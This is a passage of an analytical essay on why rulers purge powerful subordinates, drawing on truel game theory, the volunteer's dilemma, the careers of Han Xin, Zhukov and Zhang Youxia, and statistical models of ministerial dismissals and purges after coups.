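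The worst shot is the most likely to survive, and the best shot is the least likely. A, the worst shot, would lower his chance by trying to hit someone instead of firing into the air. If he aims at B and hits, C kills him on the next shot. If he misses, his chance is 25/63, the same as if he had fired into the air. Aiming at B therefore gives him a chance of 2/3 × 25/63, or about 26 percent. If he aims at C and hits, B shoots first in the final duel, and A's chance falls to 1/7. Including the possibility of a miss, aiming at C gives him 1/3 × 1/7 + 2/3 × 25/63, or about 31 percent.

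All three want to survive, and B targets C because of C's aim, not because C wants something different. But C is also unlucky to shoot last, as Flitney and Abbott point out.

Drawing lots before each shot to decide who fires removes that disadvantage. Now A does better to aim at C than to waste his shot. C makes the first hit half the time, killing B, and then beats A with a chance of 3/4, so C's overall chance of winning is 3/8.

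| | A (hits 1 in 3) | B (hits 2 in 3) | C (never misses) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed order A, B, C | 40% | 38% | 22% |
| Random order | 29% | 33% | 37.5% |

When the same three people fire in random order, the best shot is the most likely to win even though both of the others aim at him, so the original result depends heavily on the order of fire. But the best shot can still do worst when the order is random. In an example from Ferguson, shooters with accuracies of 80, 60 and 40 percent have about a 30, 33 and 37 percent chance of winning, respectively, because being the common target hurts the best shot's chances more than his accuracy helps them.

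Amengual and Toral, in *Truels, or the survival of the weakest*, find that in the random-order game each player's best response is always to aim at the strongest opponent, yet the best shot is still the favourite over the largest range of accuracies. If many people of different abilities play each other in threes, the best shots win most often. But with *N* players, the other *N* − 1 all aim at the best shot, and his chance of survival falls as *N* grows. In simulations with four players, the most accurate players were most often the first eliminated.

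A strong man is therefore in most danger when several people can hurt him and all of them know how strong he is. Even then, he may be strong enough to survive. A real general, unlike C, can also join with A against B.

### Why nobody defends him

In the three-way duel, A does well by letting the other two fight. A dictator's allies may also stand aside when he attacks one of them, even if they would be safer with a weaker dictator. *Strong elites, weak resistance* (2026) examines why ruling coalitions may not resist a leader who is gathering power at their expense, even when they are able to.

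One explanation is free riding. If somebody stops the dictator, every member of the coalition is safer, including those who did nothing, but whoever tries risks his position and perhaps his life. A member who is the only one strong enough to resist can't leave it to someone else, but if ten members are strong enough, each can hope that one of the other nine will do it.

The volunteer's dilemma, a standard game, shows how this can go wrong. Suppose that any one of *n* powerful allies could stop a purge. Success is worth *b* to each of them, and whoever acts pays a cost *c*, which is less than *b*. If each stands aside with probability *q*, an ally is indifferent between acting and waiting when the cost equals what he would lose by waiting:

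*c* = *b* × *q*<sup>*n* − 1</sup>.

The chance that nobody acts is *q*<sup>*n*</sup>. If the cost is a quarter of the benefit, a single ally always acts. With two allies there is a 6 percent chance that nobody does, with five it is 18 percent, and with ten it is 21 percent. Adding more people who could stop the dictator makes it less likely that anyone will. (If it takes several allies acting together, they also have to coordinate, which the calculation ignores.)

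A recent statistical study of dictatorships since 1946 tests whether armies and ruling parties free ride on each other's resistance to the leader. It measures visible resistance by counting attempts, including failed ones, by insiders to replace the leader while keeping the regime. The army and party officials each attempt fewer of these coups where the other is stronger. Armies built around armoured vehicles find coups harder to carry out, so if party officials normally leave resistance to the army, they should attempt more coups themselves where the army is more mechanized. Consistent with this, an increase of one standard deviation in mechanization is associated with a 12 percent increase in the likelihood of a coup led by party officials.

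The mechanization result is only indirect evidence about purges, because attempting a coup isn't the same as defending a colleague. A missing coup can also mean that everyone is content, although the statistical model is meant to account for that. Or the army may not attempt a coup because it expects the party to fight for the dictator. Kaire (2022), in *Can't coalesce, can't constrain*, argues that regime members who lack cohesion can lose their influence over the dictator even when he shares a great deal of power with them. On this view, the general's colleagues fail to defend him because they don't agree that he should be saved, not because they are waiting for somebody else to do it. The mechanization result fits free riding somewhat better, but the study describes its findings as preliminary and doesn't claim to have separated the two explanations.

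In the coalition whose members have strengths of 3, 4, 5 and 10, the three weaker members all gain from purging the strongest. Any of them who took his side would be helping a man who could throw them out next. The purge therefore doesn't require free riding.

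## Ability, popularity and position: Han Xin, Zhukov and Zhang Youxia

The coalition model gives each person one number for his power. For a real general, that number would have to cover several things, mainly ability, popularity and position, and a ruler can take some of these away much more easily than others.

Ability means skill at war, politics or organisation. An able man is no danger without followers, but he can do more than others with the same soldiers, or as much with fewer and worse ones. He keeps his skill after the ruler dismisses him, so the ruler has to worry about any army he might later command.

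Popularity helps a coup leader mainly by changing what officers expect each other to do. An officer who hears that a coup has begun wants to end up on the winning side, and he is likely to guess that the others will follow a man whom everyone admires. Suppose there are five regiments in the capital and a coup succeeds if at least three of their commanders join it. If each commander independently has a 30 percent chance of joining, the coup has a 16 percent chance of success. If a more popular leader doubles each commander's chance of joining to 60 percent, the coup's chance of success rises about fourfold, to 68 percent. Real commanders also watch each other, which probably makes popularity matter even more.

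Position means the powers of an office. A military chief can order troops to move, control what the ruler hears about them, and promote people who then owe him their careers. He loses the right to give orders when he loses the office, but the people he promoted may stay grateful for years.

Nobody has only one of ability, popularity and position. Han Xin, Georgy Zhukov and Zhang Youxia all commanded armies and had admirers, but ability stands out in Han Xin's case, popularity in Zhukov's and position in Zhang's.

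### Han Xin

Han Xin was the general who won much of northern China for Liu Bang, the founder of the Han dynasty. Most of the evidence about him comes from the historian Sima Qian, who wrote about a century later and tells his story in chapter 92 of *Records of the Grand Historian*. Han Xin joined Liu Bang in 206 BC, when Liu Bang was one of several kings fighting over the former Qin empire and was weaker than his enemy Xiang Yu. Over the next three years Xiang Yu repeatedly beat Liu Bang, while Han Xin conquered Wei, Dai, Zhao and Qi and frightened Yan into submitting.

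Chapter 92 contains good evidence that Han Xin didn't owe this to the size or quality of his army. After Han Xin beat Wei and Dai, Liu Bang took his best troops for the war against Xiang Yu. Han Xin used the troops he had left to attack Zhao, whose army Sima Qian puts at 200,000. He drew up his men with a river behind them. Meanwhile 2,000 of his horsemen slipped into the empty enemy camp and filled it with Han flags, and the Zhao soldiers fled when they saw them. When his officers asked afterwards why he had broken the rule against fighting with water at his back, he told them that he might as well have been leading a crowd from the market, and that such men would only fight if they had no way out.

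Taking away his troops therefore didn't weaken him for long. In 204, after another defeat, Liu Bang rode into Han Xin's camp at dawn pretending to be a messenger, and took the seals of command while Han Xin was still in bed. Han Xin gathered the soldiers left in Zhao and conquered Qi with them.

Han Xin had his best chance to break away in 203, when Liu Bang and Xiang Yu were deadlocked. Xiang Yu's envoy told him that whichever king he backed would win, and suggested that he back neither and keep a third of the empire for himself. Han Xin refused. He said Xiang Yu had ignored his advice when he served under him, whereas Liu Bang had given him an army, the clothes off his own back and food from his own table. The strategist Kuai Tong then urged the same plan, warning that a general is in danger once his courage and skill frighten his ruler. Han Xin thought about it for several days and refused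 again. He couldn't bear to turn on Liu Bang, and he thought Liu Bang wouldn't take Qi from him after all he had done.

His record wasn't spotless, though. Earlier that year, while Liu Bang was under siege, Han Xin had asked for the title of acting king of Qi. Liu Bang was furious until two advisers trod on his foot and whispered that he was in no position to refuse. Later Han Xin failed to turn up for a joint attack on Xiang Yu until Liu Bang promised him more land. None of this was plotting, but Liu Bang could reasonably have concluded that Han Xin's loyalty depended on being rewarded.

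After Xiang Yu's defeat in 202, Liu Bang rode into Han Xin's camp, took his army again and moved him from Qi to the kingdom of Chu. The next year somebody wrote to Liu Bang, by then emperor, accusing Han Xin of planning a revolt. According to chapter 56 of Sima Qian's history, Liu Bang's adviser Chen Ping responded to the letter by asking him whether his troops were better than Han Xin's, and whether any of his generals was a match for Han Xin. Liu Bang said no to both. Chen Ping therefore advised him to announce a tour of the south and seize Han Xin when he came to pay his respects. Liu Bang did so and captured him.

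In Sima Qian's telling, neither man asks whether the accusation is true. This is weak evidence that the decision was based on capability, because Chen Ping was advising on how to make an arrest and would have asked the same questions if he had been sure of Han Xin's guilt. Liu Bang's next actions are better evidence. He pardoned Han Xin, reduced him from king to marquis and kept him in the capital, which would be a strange way to treat a man he believed to be a traitor. Liu Bang did have some grounds for suspicion, because Han Xin had toured his new kingdom with troops drawn up around him and had sheltered one of Xiang Yu's generals. Sima Qian adds that Han Xin now knew the emperor feared and hated his ability, and stayed away from court by claiming to be ill. This describes the capability motive directly, but it is a historian's account of what Han Xin believed about Liu Bang.

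Chen Xi, a general on the northern frontier, rebelled in 197, and Liu Bang went to fight him. According to chapter 92, Han Xin had urged Chen Xi to rebel and planned to forge an edict freeing the convicts and slaves in the capital, then lead them against Empress Lü and the crown prince. Han Xin was going to execute a member of his household for offending him, and the man's brother told the empress about the plot. In 196, she and the chief minister, Xiao He, lured Han Xin to the palace with a false report that Chen Xi was dead. She had him beheaded there and his relatives killed. Liu Bang was both pleased and sorry when he came home and heard the news.

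### How far to trust the story of the plot

Han Xin and Chen Xi supposedly made their plan alone in a courtyard, after sending the attendants away. Both died without a trial, so the account of their conversation must have come from the informer or the empress's officials, or been invented by someone else. The informer wanted to save his brother and the officials needed to justify killing Han Xin, so both had reason to make him look guilty.

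In chapter 93, Sima Qian gives a second explanation of Chen Xi's revolt that doesn't involve Han Xin. In that version, officials were investigating the crimes of Chen Xi's many followers, and he became afraid when some of the evidence implicated him. Han Xin's alleged plan is also odd, because he had refused to rebel when he had a kingdom and a victorious army, yet now he supposedly planned to do it with convicts. The eighteenth-century scholar Liang Yusheng concluded that the informer had lied and that the empress and Xiao He had embellished the charge.

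Han Xin may still have been guilty. After 203, Liu Bang took away his kingdom, and Han Xin openly resented ranking with generals he considered his inferiors. By then he was like Machiavelli's captain, who was loyal at first but had good reason to regret it. His earlier refusals are evidence only of what he wanted before he stopped trusting Liu Bang.

Sima Qian could hardly have written that the dynasty's founders had murdered an innocent man. He served Liu Bang's great-grandson, Emperor Wu, who had him castrated for defending a defeated general. He ends the chapter by remarking that Han Xin plotted treason only once the empire was at peace, and that the destruction of Han Xin's family was fitting. Some readers take this as irony, because that would have been a stupid time to rebel. They may be right, but because he had reason to be careful, readers can easily see irony he didn't intend.

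The same doubts apply to the scenes in which Han Xin looks loyal. The speeches in 203 are long and polished, but nobody took notes of them either. Kuai Tong was a professional persuader who wrote up his own arguments, and Sima Qian may have used his version. The outline is much more reliable than the dialogue: Han Xin held Qi, didn't break away, and brought his army to the final battle on Liu Bang's side.

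Position is the main rival to ability as an explanation. Han Xin was one of several kings from outside Liu Bang's family, and by 195 nearly all the others had fallen too. Jia Yi, a statesman of the next generation, observed that the stronger kings had generally rebelled first, while the king of Changsha, with only 25,000 households, had stayed loyal. He attributed this to their situations, not their characters, and thought Han Xin might have survived if Liu Bang had made him a marquis instead of a king. Position explains Han Xin's arrest in 201 well, but it explains his killing less well, because by 196 he had been a marquis for five years, without an army or a kingdom, and had little left but his ability.

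But the empress killed Han Xin, and her reasons may have differed from Liu Bang's. Sima Qian writes that when Liu Bang died the following year, she considered killing all the leading generals, because they had already resented serving her husband and would resent serving a boy even more. Someone talked her out of it. If the story is true, she assumed that every general had equally bad intentions, without evidence against any of them. Under that assumption, Singer's formula ranks the generals by capability.

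### Zhukov in 1946

Marshal Georgy Zhukov was the most famous Soviet commander of the Second World War. He was deputy supreme commander under Joseph Stalin, his troops took Berlin, and he accepted the German surrender. In June 1945 he reviewed the victory parade on horseback while Stalin watched from Lenin's mausoleum. Stalin put him in charge of the ground forces in March 1946, dismissed him in June and sent him to command the Odessa military district. This was a demotion rather than a purge as defined here, because Zhukov still had a command.

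Officers all over the army had served under Zhukov, and ordinary people knew his face. Later events suggest that these connections and his fame made him politically useful. Stalin's successors used him to arrest Beria in 1953. In June 1957 he backed Nikita Khrushchev against a majority of the party leadership, and Khrushchev won. Four months later Khrushchev dismissed him. But the men who turned to Zhukov in those crises had also given him the offices he held at the time, so he brought the authority of those offices as well as his fame. He did not try to take power for himself in either crisis.

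The 1946 case against Zhukov began in April, when the security police arrested Alexander Novikov, the head of the air force, over the delivery of defective aircraft. About a week later Novikov signed a long statement to Stalin that was largely about Zhukov. In it he described Zhukov as vain and hungry for power, and reported conversations in which Zhukov had belittled Stalin's part in the victory. After Stalin's death, Novikov said that his interrogators had questioned him day and night, kept him from sleeping and given him a finished text to sign.

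On 1 June Stalin had the statement read to a meeting of military and party leaders. According to Zhukov's later account, the politicians attacked him, while several of the marshals said he was difficult but no conspirator. In a secret order on 9 June, Stalin accused Zhukov of losing all modesty and of claiming to have planned every major operation of the war, including some he had nothing to do with. Stalin disputed Zhukov's part in planning the Stalingrad counter-offensive and insisted that other marshals had shared in taking Berlin. He also accused Zhukov of gathering failed and disgruntled commanders around himself.

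Novikov's statement is nearly worthless as evidence, given how the police got it. Still, Zhukov was proud, with good reason, and may well have said some of what Novikov reported. But even if he said all of it, taking too much credit for a victory isn't working against the ruler. The accusation about disgruntled commanders comes closer to disloyalty, but it amounts to saying that Zhukov had a following and describing the followers in the worst possible way.

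Zhukov told the writer Konstantin Simonov that Beria had wanted to arrest him and that Stalin had refused, saying he knew Zhukov too well to believe the accusations. If the story is true, Stalin considered his general loyal and removed him anyway, which would support the stronger claim about purges. But Zhukov heard it from other people, and he would have liked to believe it.

Stalin's choice of Zhukov's successor is more informative. He gave the ground forces to Ivan Konev, another celebrated marshal, so he doesn't seem to have been worried about having a war hero in the job. Zhukov differed from Konev in the scale of his fame.

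But Stalin may have resented Zhukov's fame without fearing it. A vain ruler who wanted credit for the victory would demote the marshal, correct the record of his battles and keep him out of the newspapers, much as Machiavelli's frightened prince treats his captain. Stalin's order doesn't show which motive he had. The mild punishment counts somewhat against fear, because Stalin had marshals shot in the 1930s and left Zhukov in command of troops in 1946. But that command was in Odessa, far from Moscow, and Stalin may have thought the distance was enough to make Zhukov harmless.

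Corruption doesn't explain the demotion well. The police found furs, carpets and paintings from Germany in Zhukov's homes in January 1948, a year and a half after Stalin had sent him away. A general tightening of control after the war explains more, because Stalin also moved against the heads of the air force and the navy. That tightening could have included Zhukov whether or not he was popular.

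### Zhang Youxia

Until January 2026 Zhang Youxia was China's most senior officer. He was a vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces and is chaired by Xi Jinping. Xi and Zhang are both sons of revolutionary commanders who fought side by side in the 1940s. *How China's Xi Purged His 'Big Brother' to Achieve Absolute Power*, a Wall Street Journal report that ran in the Hindustan Times, describes them as childhood friends. In 2022 Xi kept Zhang on past the customary retirement age and promoted him to the top officer's post.

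Zhang's position gave him authority over troops, and he had also had time to build a network. He commanded the Shenyang military region, in the north-east, from 2007 to 2012, and the Journal reports that he built deep loyalties there. It also reports that Xi set up a task force to investigate those years, and that its members stayed in hotels in Shenyang instead of on military bases, where Zhang might have had friends. A few days before the arrest, Xi had also changed the commander of the force that guards Beijing. These precautions suggest that Xi took Zhang's power seriously, but they don't show that it was why he arrested him. A prudent ruler would take them before arresting his top general for any reason, including theft.

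The Journal's sources say security men intercepted Zhang on 19 January on his way to a party meeting. The defence ministry announced on 24 January that he and Liu Zhenli, the chief of the joint staff, were under investigation. AFP's *China removes high-ranking officers Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli from key military body* (2026) reports that they were removed from the state's military commission on 28 August. On 21 September the Politburo, the party's two dozen or so top leaders, expelled them from the party. The wider Central Committee confirmed the expulsions in late October.

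#### The official charges

The authorities accused Zhang of somewhat different things in January and September. In January the army newspaper, PLA Daily, published an editorial, which Erickson (2026) reproduces in full in *Breaking News Bombshell! Official Confirmation*. In the translation by Sinocism, a newsletter on Chinese politics, the editors wrote that Zhang and Liu had "seriously trampled upon and undermined the CMC Chairman Responsibility System". This system gives Xi, as chairman, the final say in military affairs. ISDP's *Command without Trust* takes the phrase to imply disloyalty to Xi himself. The editors also blamed the two men for damaging the army's fighting strength, and for political problems and corruption that weakened the party's control.

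Xinhua's *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026) lists the September charges. Investigators found that the two generals had formed "self-serving cliques", been disloyal and dishonest to the party, taken huge bribes in return for promotions and neglected their duties. The Chinese text, *张又侠、刘振立严重违纪违法被开除党籍军籍* (2026), adds that they accepted improper gifts and failed to control their relatives and staff, but does not mention the chairman responsibility system. Neither set of charges includes a coup plot, and the authorities published no evidence with either.

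The charge of forming cliques is hard to classify as a matter of either capability or conduct. A general who has promoted people for decades inevitably has a network of officers who owe him something. If the party treats that network as an offence, having the means to challenge Xi is already misconduct. Stalin's complaint about Zhukov's disgruntled commanders blurred the same distinction.

The party has sent the case to military prosecutors, but no public trial had followed by early November. On 5 November Xinhua announced bribery charges against Ma Xingrui, a civilian expelled from the Politburo. Reuters called this the first case from the October purge to reach the courts, according to Segye Ilbo's *'우주방 거물' 마싱루이 기소…5중전회 칼바람 법정으로*. Zhang may face a severe sentence. In May a court gave two former defence ministers, Wei Fenghe and Li Shangfu, suspended death sentences, according to LB.ua's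 *Колишніх топ-генералів Китаю виключили з партії* (2026).

#### The unverified allegations

The official texts omit the most dramatic accusation against Zhang, that he leaked information about China's nuclear weapons to the United States. The Carnegie Endowment's *Proliferation News* (2026) carries the opening of the original Wall Street Journal report, whose sources said officials made this accusation at a briefing for senior officers on the morning of 24 January. According to the sources, officials also accused him there of taking bribes, including one for getting an officer promoted to defence minister.

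The Journal later wrote that it could not verify these allegations, and that party leaders had a history of smearing their enemies. Its sources may have reported the briefing accurately, but that would only show what officials told the generals, not what Zhang did. If he did pass nuclear secrets to the United States, he was disloyal and his case has little to do with capability. The September charges don't mention the alleged leak, but this counts only slightly against the story, because a government might well keep such a leak quiet.

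#### Why Xi removed him

In *Why Is Xi Still Purging His Generals?*, Joel Wuthnow, who studies the Chinese military, gives the most careful test of the explanations for the recent purges. He examines the careers of 43 officers who fell between 2023 and December 2025, just before Zhang did, and considers four explanations: a clean-up of one corrupt sector, a fight between factions, Xi's desire to consolidate power, and a general effort to get the military ready for war by 2027.

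He finds most support for readiness. The purge began with the Rocket Force, which runs China's land-based missiles, and with equipment purchasing. It spread to other parts of the military after Xi's June 2024 speech on corruption. Of the 25 officers purged between then and December 2025, 16 were operational commanders, who would have to fight the war. Xi had himself appointed the men he was removing. Few had strong career ties to Zhang, so they weren't obviously part of his network.

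The readiness explanation also accounts for the order of these purges better than a ranking by the ability to carry out a coup. A ruler worried about a coup would presumably start with the army units nearest the capital, because missile crews and naval officers are of little use for seizing a government compound.

In Zhang's case, by contrast, Wuthnow considers power consolidation the most relevant explanation. In October 2025 Xi removed the other vice-chairman, He Weidong, which left Zhang and Liu as the only members of the commission with experience of running operations. Zhang may then have looked like an unacceptable threat. On this reading, Xi made Zhang more dangerous by removing the people around him, much as the death of the strongest member exposes the next strongest in the coalition model.

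*PLA Autonomy and the Chinese Military Purges*, by Phillip Saunders of the US National Defense University, argues instead that Xi purged the others in stages to isolate Zhang before moving against him, and probably let Zhang think he was part of the solution. If so, the earlier removals weakened Zhang. Both accounts could be partly right, because the fall of a colleague can leave a man with more authority and fewer allies. But it is hard to tell from the sequence alone whether Xi was reacting to a new threat or finishing an old plan.

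Saunders also doesn't claim to know what worried Xi. He suspects Xi had concluded that running the military through trusted generals wasn't working, and lists corruption, loyalty, responsiveness to orders and failure to modernise as possible reasons. Analysis from the Jamestown Foundation is more definite. It traces Zhang's fall to differences with Xi over how to develop the military, which it also treats as a serious political threat. If that is right, Zhang fell for something he did, since refusing or delaying an order is conduct even if it isn't a coup attempt.

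Some analysts don't see Zhang as a rival. Jon Czin, a former China analyst at the CIA, told the Journal that Xi's earlier purges had hit political rivals or distant peers, whereas he was now "really going after his friends". Czin took the purge as a sign that Xi had lost all patience with the military as an institution. On this reading, Zhang fell because he ran an organisation that had let Xi down. The ease of the arrest fits this view, since most of the high command learned of it only days later and nobody is known to have resisted. But a dangerous man would also be easy to arrest if he were caught early enough, and Xi may have acted when he did for that reason.

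Corruption is plausible too, but it doesn't explain much about why Xi purged Zhang Youxia in particular. Saunders thinks that most, and maybe all, of the officers old and experienced enough for the top jobs were complicit. If so, proof that Zhang took bribes would barely distinguish him from his colleagues. Saunders cites evidence that Zhang Shengmin, the head of military discipline, was under investigation for corruption in 2023, yet he is now the only member of the commission besides Xi. According to Mint's *Who is Zhang Shengmin?*, he joined the Politburo in October.

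Wuthnow compares Zhang Shengmin with Kliment Voroshilov, the political officer whom Stalin kept while purging most of his other marshals. On that comparison, Xi, like Stalin, spared the man who lacked the expertise to threaten him. But Zhang also ran the investigations, so Xi may have kept him because he was useful. Only one of the six generals on the 2022 commission survived the purge, so there is very little to compare.

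The only direct report of Xi's thinking comes from people close to decision-making, who told the Journal anonymously that he considered the senior officers' patronage networks a serious threat to his authority. They may be right, but officials who have to explain an arrest have reason to describe the person arrested as dangerous.

### Which case fits best

Han Xin's fall best fits removal for capability alone, and his arrest in 201 fits better than his killing in 196. Liu Bang had already taken Han Xin's army twice without accusing him of anything. He then took Han Xin's kingdom on the basis of an anonymous letter, but let him live. Liu Bang would probably have killed him if he had been sure of the charge, and could have left him in Chu if he had thought him harmless. Both decisions make sense if Liu Bang saw Han Xin as loyal but too able to trust with a kingdom. They also make sense, though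 less neatly, if Liu Bang half believed the letter. Because Han Xin kept a title, the arrest was a demotion and not strictly a purge.

Zhukov comes next. Nobody has produced good evidence that he plotted, and a second-hand story says Stalin thought him loyal. But Stalin's jealousy explains the demotion as well as fear does. Zhang's fall is the only one of the three that is both recent and a full expulsion from power, but it is the weakest evidence for the capability rule, because corruption, disobedience and failure in office are all still possible explanations. That may change if the party ever opens its archives.

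All three men also had rivals who were nearly as capable and did much better. Liu Bang's generals Zhou Bo and Guan Ying outlived him, and Konev got Zhukov's job. A defender of the capability rule can easily say after the fact that these men, or any others who survived, were slightly less dangerous. The three cases are famous partly because they make good stories about ungrateful rulers, while powerful subordinates who died in office after decades of favour attract less attention. Only a comparison of many careers, including uneventful ones, could show whether power usually endangers the people who hold it.

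## When rulers strike

Han Xin, Zhukov and Zhang Youxia were all powerful for years before their rulers moved against them, so capability can't fully explain when a ruler strikes. An ally usually becomes more dangerous the longer he holds office, so the ruler has reason to remove him early. But trying to remove him may provoke the coup the ruler fears, which is a reason to wait until the ally and his friends can't fight back.

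### How a minister becomes dangerous

*The Dictator's Inner Circle* (Francois, Rainer and Trebbi, 2014) models a leader who monitors each minister's ability and desire to stage a coup.

A new minister has no capacity to stage a coup. Each year he makes more connections inside the government, and his capacity grows by a random amount. It grows faster in a senior post, such as defence, than in a junior one, such as sport. Once his capacity passes a fixed threshold, he can attempt a coup. The leader knows each minister's capacity and can dismiss him before he gets the chance to attempt one.

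Whether the minister wants a coup depends on what he would be giving up. If it would succeed with probability γ, he prefers his post as long as

γ × value of being leader ≤ value of his post.

Both values include all future income, and a minister whose coup fails loses everything. Suppose the leadership is worth 100 to him, his post is worth 20 and γ is 15 percent. A coup attempt is then worth 15 to him, so he prefers to keep his post.

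The leader will still dismiss a minister who will later prefer a coup to his post. Suppose that in three years the post will be worth only 10 to the minister. He would then attempt a coup, so the leader will dismiss him just before that. But the minister can see the dismissal coming and would strike a year earlier, so the leader has to dismiss him earlier still. The same reasoning applies to each earlier year, back to when the minister first becomes able to stage a coup. The leader therefore dismisses him then, although he has done nothing and currently prefers his post.

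In Francois and colleagues' model, a minister is secure only after his "safe date", the point from which he will never again prefer a coup. That point can come because new regimes are fragile, so a minister who overthrows a well-established leader gives up a fairly secure post for a much riskier one. In their data, a leader has about a 17 percent chance of losing power in his first year, and about half that by his tenth. After the safe date, the leader keeps even ministers who could stage a coup, so he dismisses a minister for this ability only while that minister might some day use it.

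The model therefore predicts that a minister's hazard rate, his chance of losing his post in a given year if he has lasted until then, first rises and then drops. It rises because a minister who has served for several years has usually come part of the way to the threshold already. In Cameroon, for example, the estimates imply that a minister gains 36 percent of the capacity he needs in an average year. Adding a 10 percent chance that he leaves for an unrelated reason, such as illness, the model's formula gives these hazards:

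| Year in office | Chance of passing the threshold this year | Chance of losing his post under the same leader |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 6% | 16% |
| 2 | 18% | 27% |
| 3 | 31% | 38% |
| 4 | 42% | 48% |
| 5 | 51% | 56% |
| Any year after the safe date | no longer matters | 10% |

### Ministers in fifteen African countries

To test the model, Francois and colleagues used yearbooks to trace the ministers of 15 sub-Saharan countries from 1960 to 2004. They found 5,009 spells in office, lasting just over three years on average. About 59 percent ended while the same leader was in power and 31 percent ended when the leader changed. The rest had not ended when the data did.

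The model's estimates come from maximum likelihood, which finds the values that make the observed careers most probable. The estimation treats dismissal by a leader and the leader's own fall as separate risks. It allows the growth of coup capacity to vary by country and the chance of a successful coup to vary by leader.

In most of the countries the hazard does rise, typically by about half between a minister's first and fifth year. It later falls in some countries and keeps rising in others. The increase is more gradual than in the table, probably partly because the data mix ministers appointed at different distances from the leader's safe date. A minister appointed six years before that date faces six years of danger, while one appointed a year before it faces only one. In a revised version of the paper, Francois and colleagues add that this mixing turns the model's sudden drop into a smooth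 hump like the one in the data.

The fitted model closely reproduces the ministers' survival, but other explanations might too. The obvious one is that leaders sack bad ministers. If leaders recognised bad ministers quickly, the risk of dismissal would be highest at the start and then fall, which is the opposite of what happened. Francois and colleagues also tested a version of the model with extra risk of dismissal in the first year, and two standard tests favoured the original, with p-values below 1 percent.

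It is harder to rule out that leaders take years to recognise a bad minister, because a minister's risk of dismissal would then also rise and later fall. Francois and colleagues object that all such leaders should prefer experienced ministers, whose quality is better known, but in the data mainly experienced leaders appoint them. The revised version of the paper adds that about a third of the ministers at the start of a leader's rule had served in government before, which would be odd if earlier leaders had found them incompetent. This second point is weak. Many of these ministers may have lost their earlier posts only because the leader fell, and a new leader need not trust his predecessor's judgement.

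Leaders may also rotate politicians through the cabinet to give each a turn at the spoils. Francois and colleagues reply that this would explain why ministers' risk of dismissal rises but not why it later falls. In the countries where the risk never falls, however, rotation seems to explain the pattern about as well as fear of coups.

A bigger problem is that nobody measured the ministers' capacity for a coup. Time in office serves as a proxy, but other things, such as scandals and enemies in the cabinet, also build up over time. Senior ministers offer a better test, because in the model they become dangerous faster. But the main estimates treat senior and junior posts alike, and Francois and colleagues get broadly similar results for senior ministers alone. In Cameroon, the estimated growth in capacity is slower for senior ministers (0.28 of the threshold a year) than for all ministers (0.36).

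The estimated chances of a successful coup are also very small, typically between 0.1 and 0.25 percent. Francois and colleagues explain that each estimate is the chance of success multiplied by how often the leader can extract a share of a ministry's output, and that the data can't separate the two. Even so, a coup would have a one in ten chance of success only if the leader could extract that share just 1 to 2.5 percent of the time.

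The rising hazard is therefore good evidence that rulers don't quickly remove ministers for incompetence, but only moderate evidence that they remove them for capability. Not every departure from the cabinet was a purge, since some of these ministers retired, died or presumably took other posts.

### Purges that backfire

In the inner-circle model a dismissed minister can't resist, but real ones sometimes can. In 1999 the Pakistani prime minister Nawaz Sharif dismissed his army chief, Pervez Musharraf, while Musharraf was abroad. Musharraf's supporters refused to obey the replacement, and within 17 hours the army had occupied the main state buildings and arrested Sharif. *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships* (Sudduth 2016) uses this case and others like it to question the common view that rulers purge most when the threat of a coup is highest. Rulers have the most to gain from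 a purge at that point, but they are also most likely to lose power by attempting one.

Her model compares the elites' strength now with their strength later. Let *p*<sub>1</sub> be the chance that a coup would succeed today, and *p*<sub>2</sub> the chance that it would succeed later if the ruler left the elites alone. A purge of size *c* reduces the later chance to *p*<sub>2</sub>/(1 + *c*). It does nothing to today's chance, because dismissed officers still have their friends in the army for a while. The elites will tolerate the purge as long as waiting leaves them no weaker than they are today, so the largest purge the ruler can get away with is

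*c* = *p*<sub>2</sub>/*p*<sub>1</sub> − 1.

Suppose a coup has a 10 percent chance of succeeding today but would have a 40 percent chance in a few years. The ruler can then choose *c* = 3, which cuts the later chance to 10 percent and makes the elites' temporary weakness permanent. They gain nothing by fighting now. If the chances were 40 percent today and 10 percent later, he couldn't safely purge at all.

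The ruler acts because the other side is about to become stronger, as in Powell's model of war. Liu Bang's timing was similar when he took Han Xin's army as soon as Xiang Yu was beaten.

The delay before a purge takes effect matters because a ruler who can arrest a general and his closest supporters before anyone reacts has less reason to wait until they are weak. Sudduth's model treats the elites as a single player, so it can explain when a ruler purges but not whom he chooses.

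### After a successful coup

Sudduth argues that elites are weak just after a coup brings a new ruler to power. The coup showed that he had enough armed men behind him to overthrow a government, so undecided officers doubt that a plot against him would attract enough support, and they stay out. As time passes, officers can infer less from the coup about whom their colleagues support now, and plotting becomes easier again.

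Gaafar Nimeiry seized power in Sudan in 1969 and later dismissed three of the officers who had put him there. One of them, Major el Atta, tried to overthrow him. Loyal troops and officers who had refused to join el Atta fought back, the coup failed, and Nimeiry had its leaders executed.

Sudduth tested the argument by recording military purges, as reported in the news, by 438 leaders in 111 authoritarian countries from 1969 to 2003. She counted removals and demotions of officers and of the civilians in charge of the security forces. She left out dismissals purely for incompetence and the punishment of people who had fought against the new ruler during his coup. Rulers carried out a purge in 320 of the 3,200 years of rule in the data, or one year in ten.

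In their first year, rulers who took power in a coup had about three times the odds of carrying out a purge that other rulers had. If other rulers had a 5 percent chance, for example, those who took power in a coup would have about a 14 percent chance. By the fifth year their odds were about 1.6 times as high, and after roughly the sixth year the difference was no longer statistically significant.

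The odds of a purge in these rulers' first year are still about 2.4 times as high when Sudduth excludes purges of people close to the previous leader, so the rulers weren't just clearing out the old government. Nor do all new rulers purge early. Those who had come to power by other means purged least at the start, when their risk of a coup was highest.

Sudduth also estimates each ruler's risk of losing power to a coup in each year and compares it with the usual level in his country. When the risk falls below that level, purges become more likely and rulers remove more senior officers. Her estimates imply that a fall of 1 percentage point raises the odds of a purge by about 8 to 11 percent. But this partly repeats her earlier finding, because the estimated risk depends on whether the ruler took power in a coup and how long ago.

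Coup risk may also have been low because the purges were working. This probably isn't the main explanation, since the risk is still lower for rulers who had recently taken power in a coup when Sudduth controls for purges. A harder problem is that she counts popular rivals, critics of the ruler's policies and suspected plotters together, so her results show when rulers strike but not whether the victims were loyal.

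### After a failed coup

A failed coup can give a ruler a similar opportunity. Timoneda, Escribà-Folch and Chin, in *The Rush To Personalize*, argue that it shows him who some of his enemies inside the regime are. It may also persuade the remaining elites that he is hard to overthrow, and those who fear falling under suspicion have a reason to support whatever he does next.

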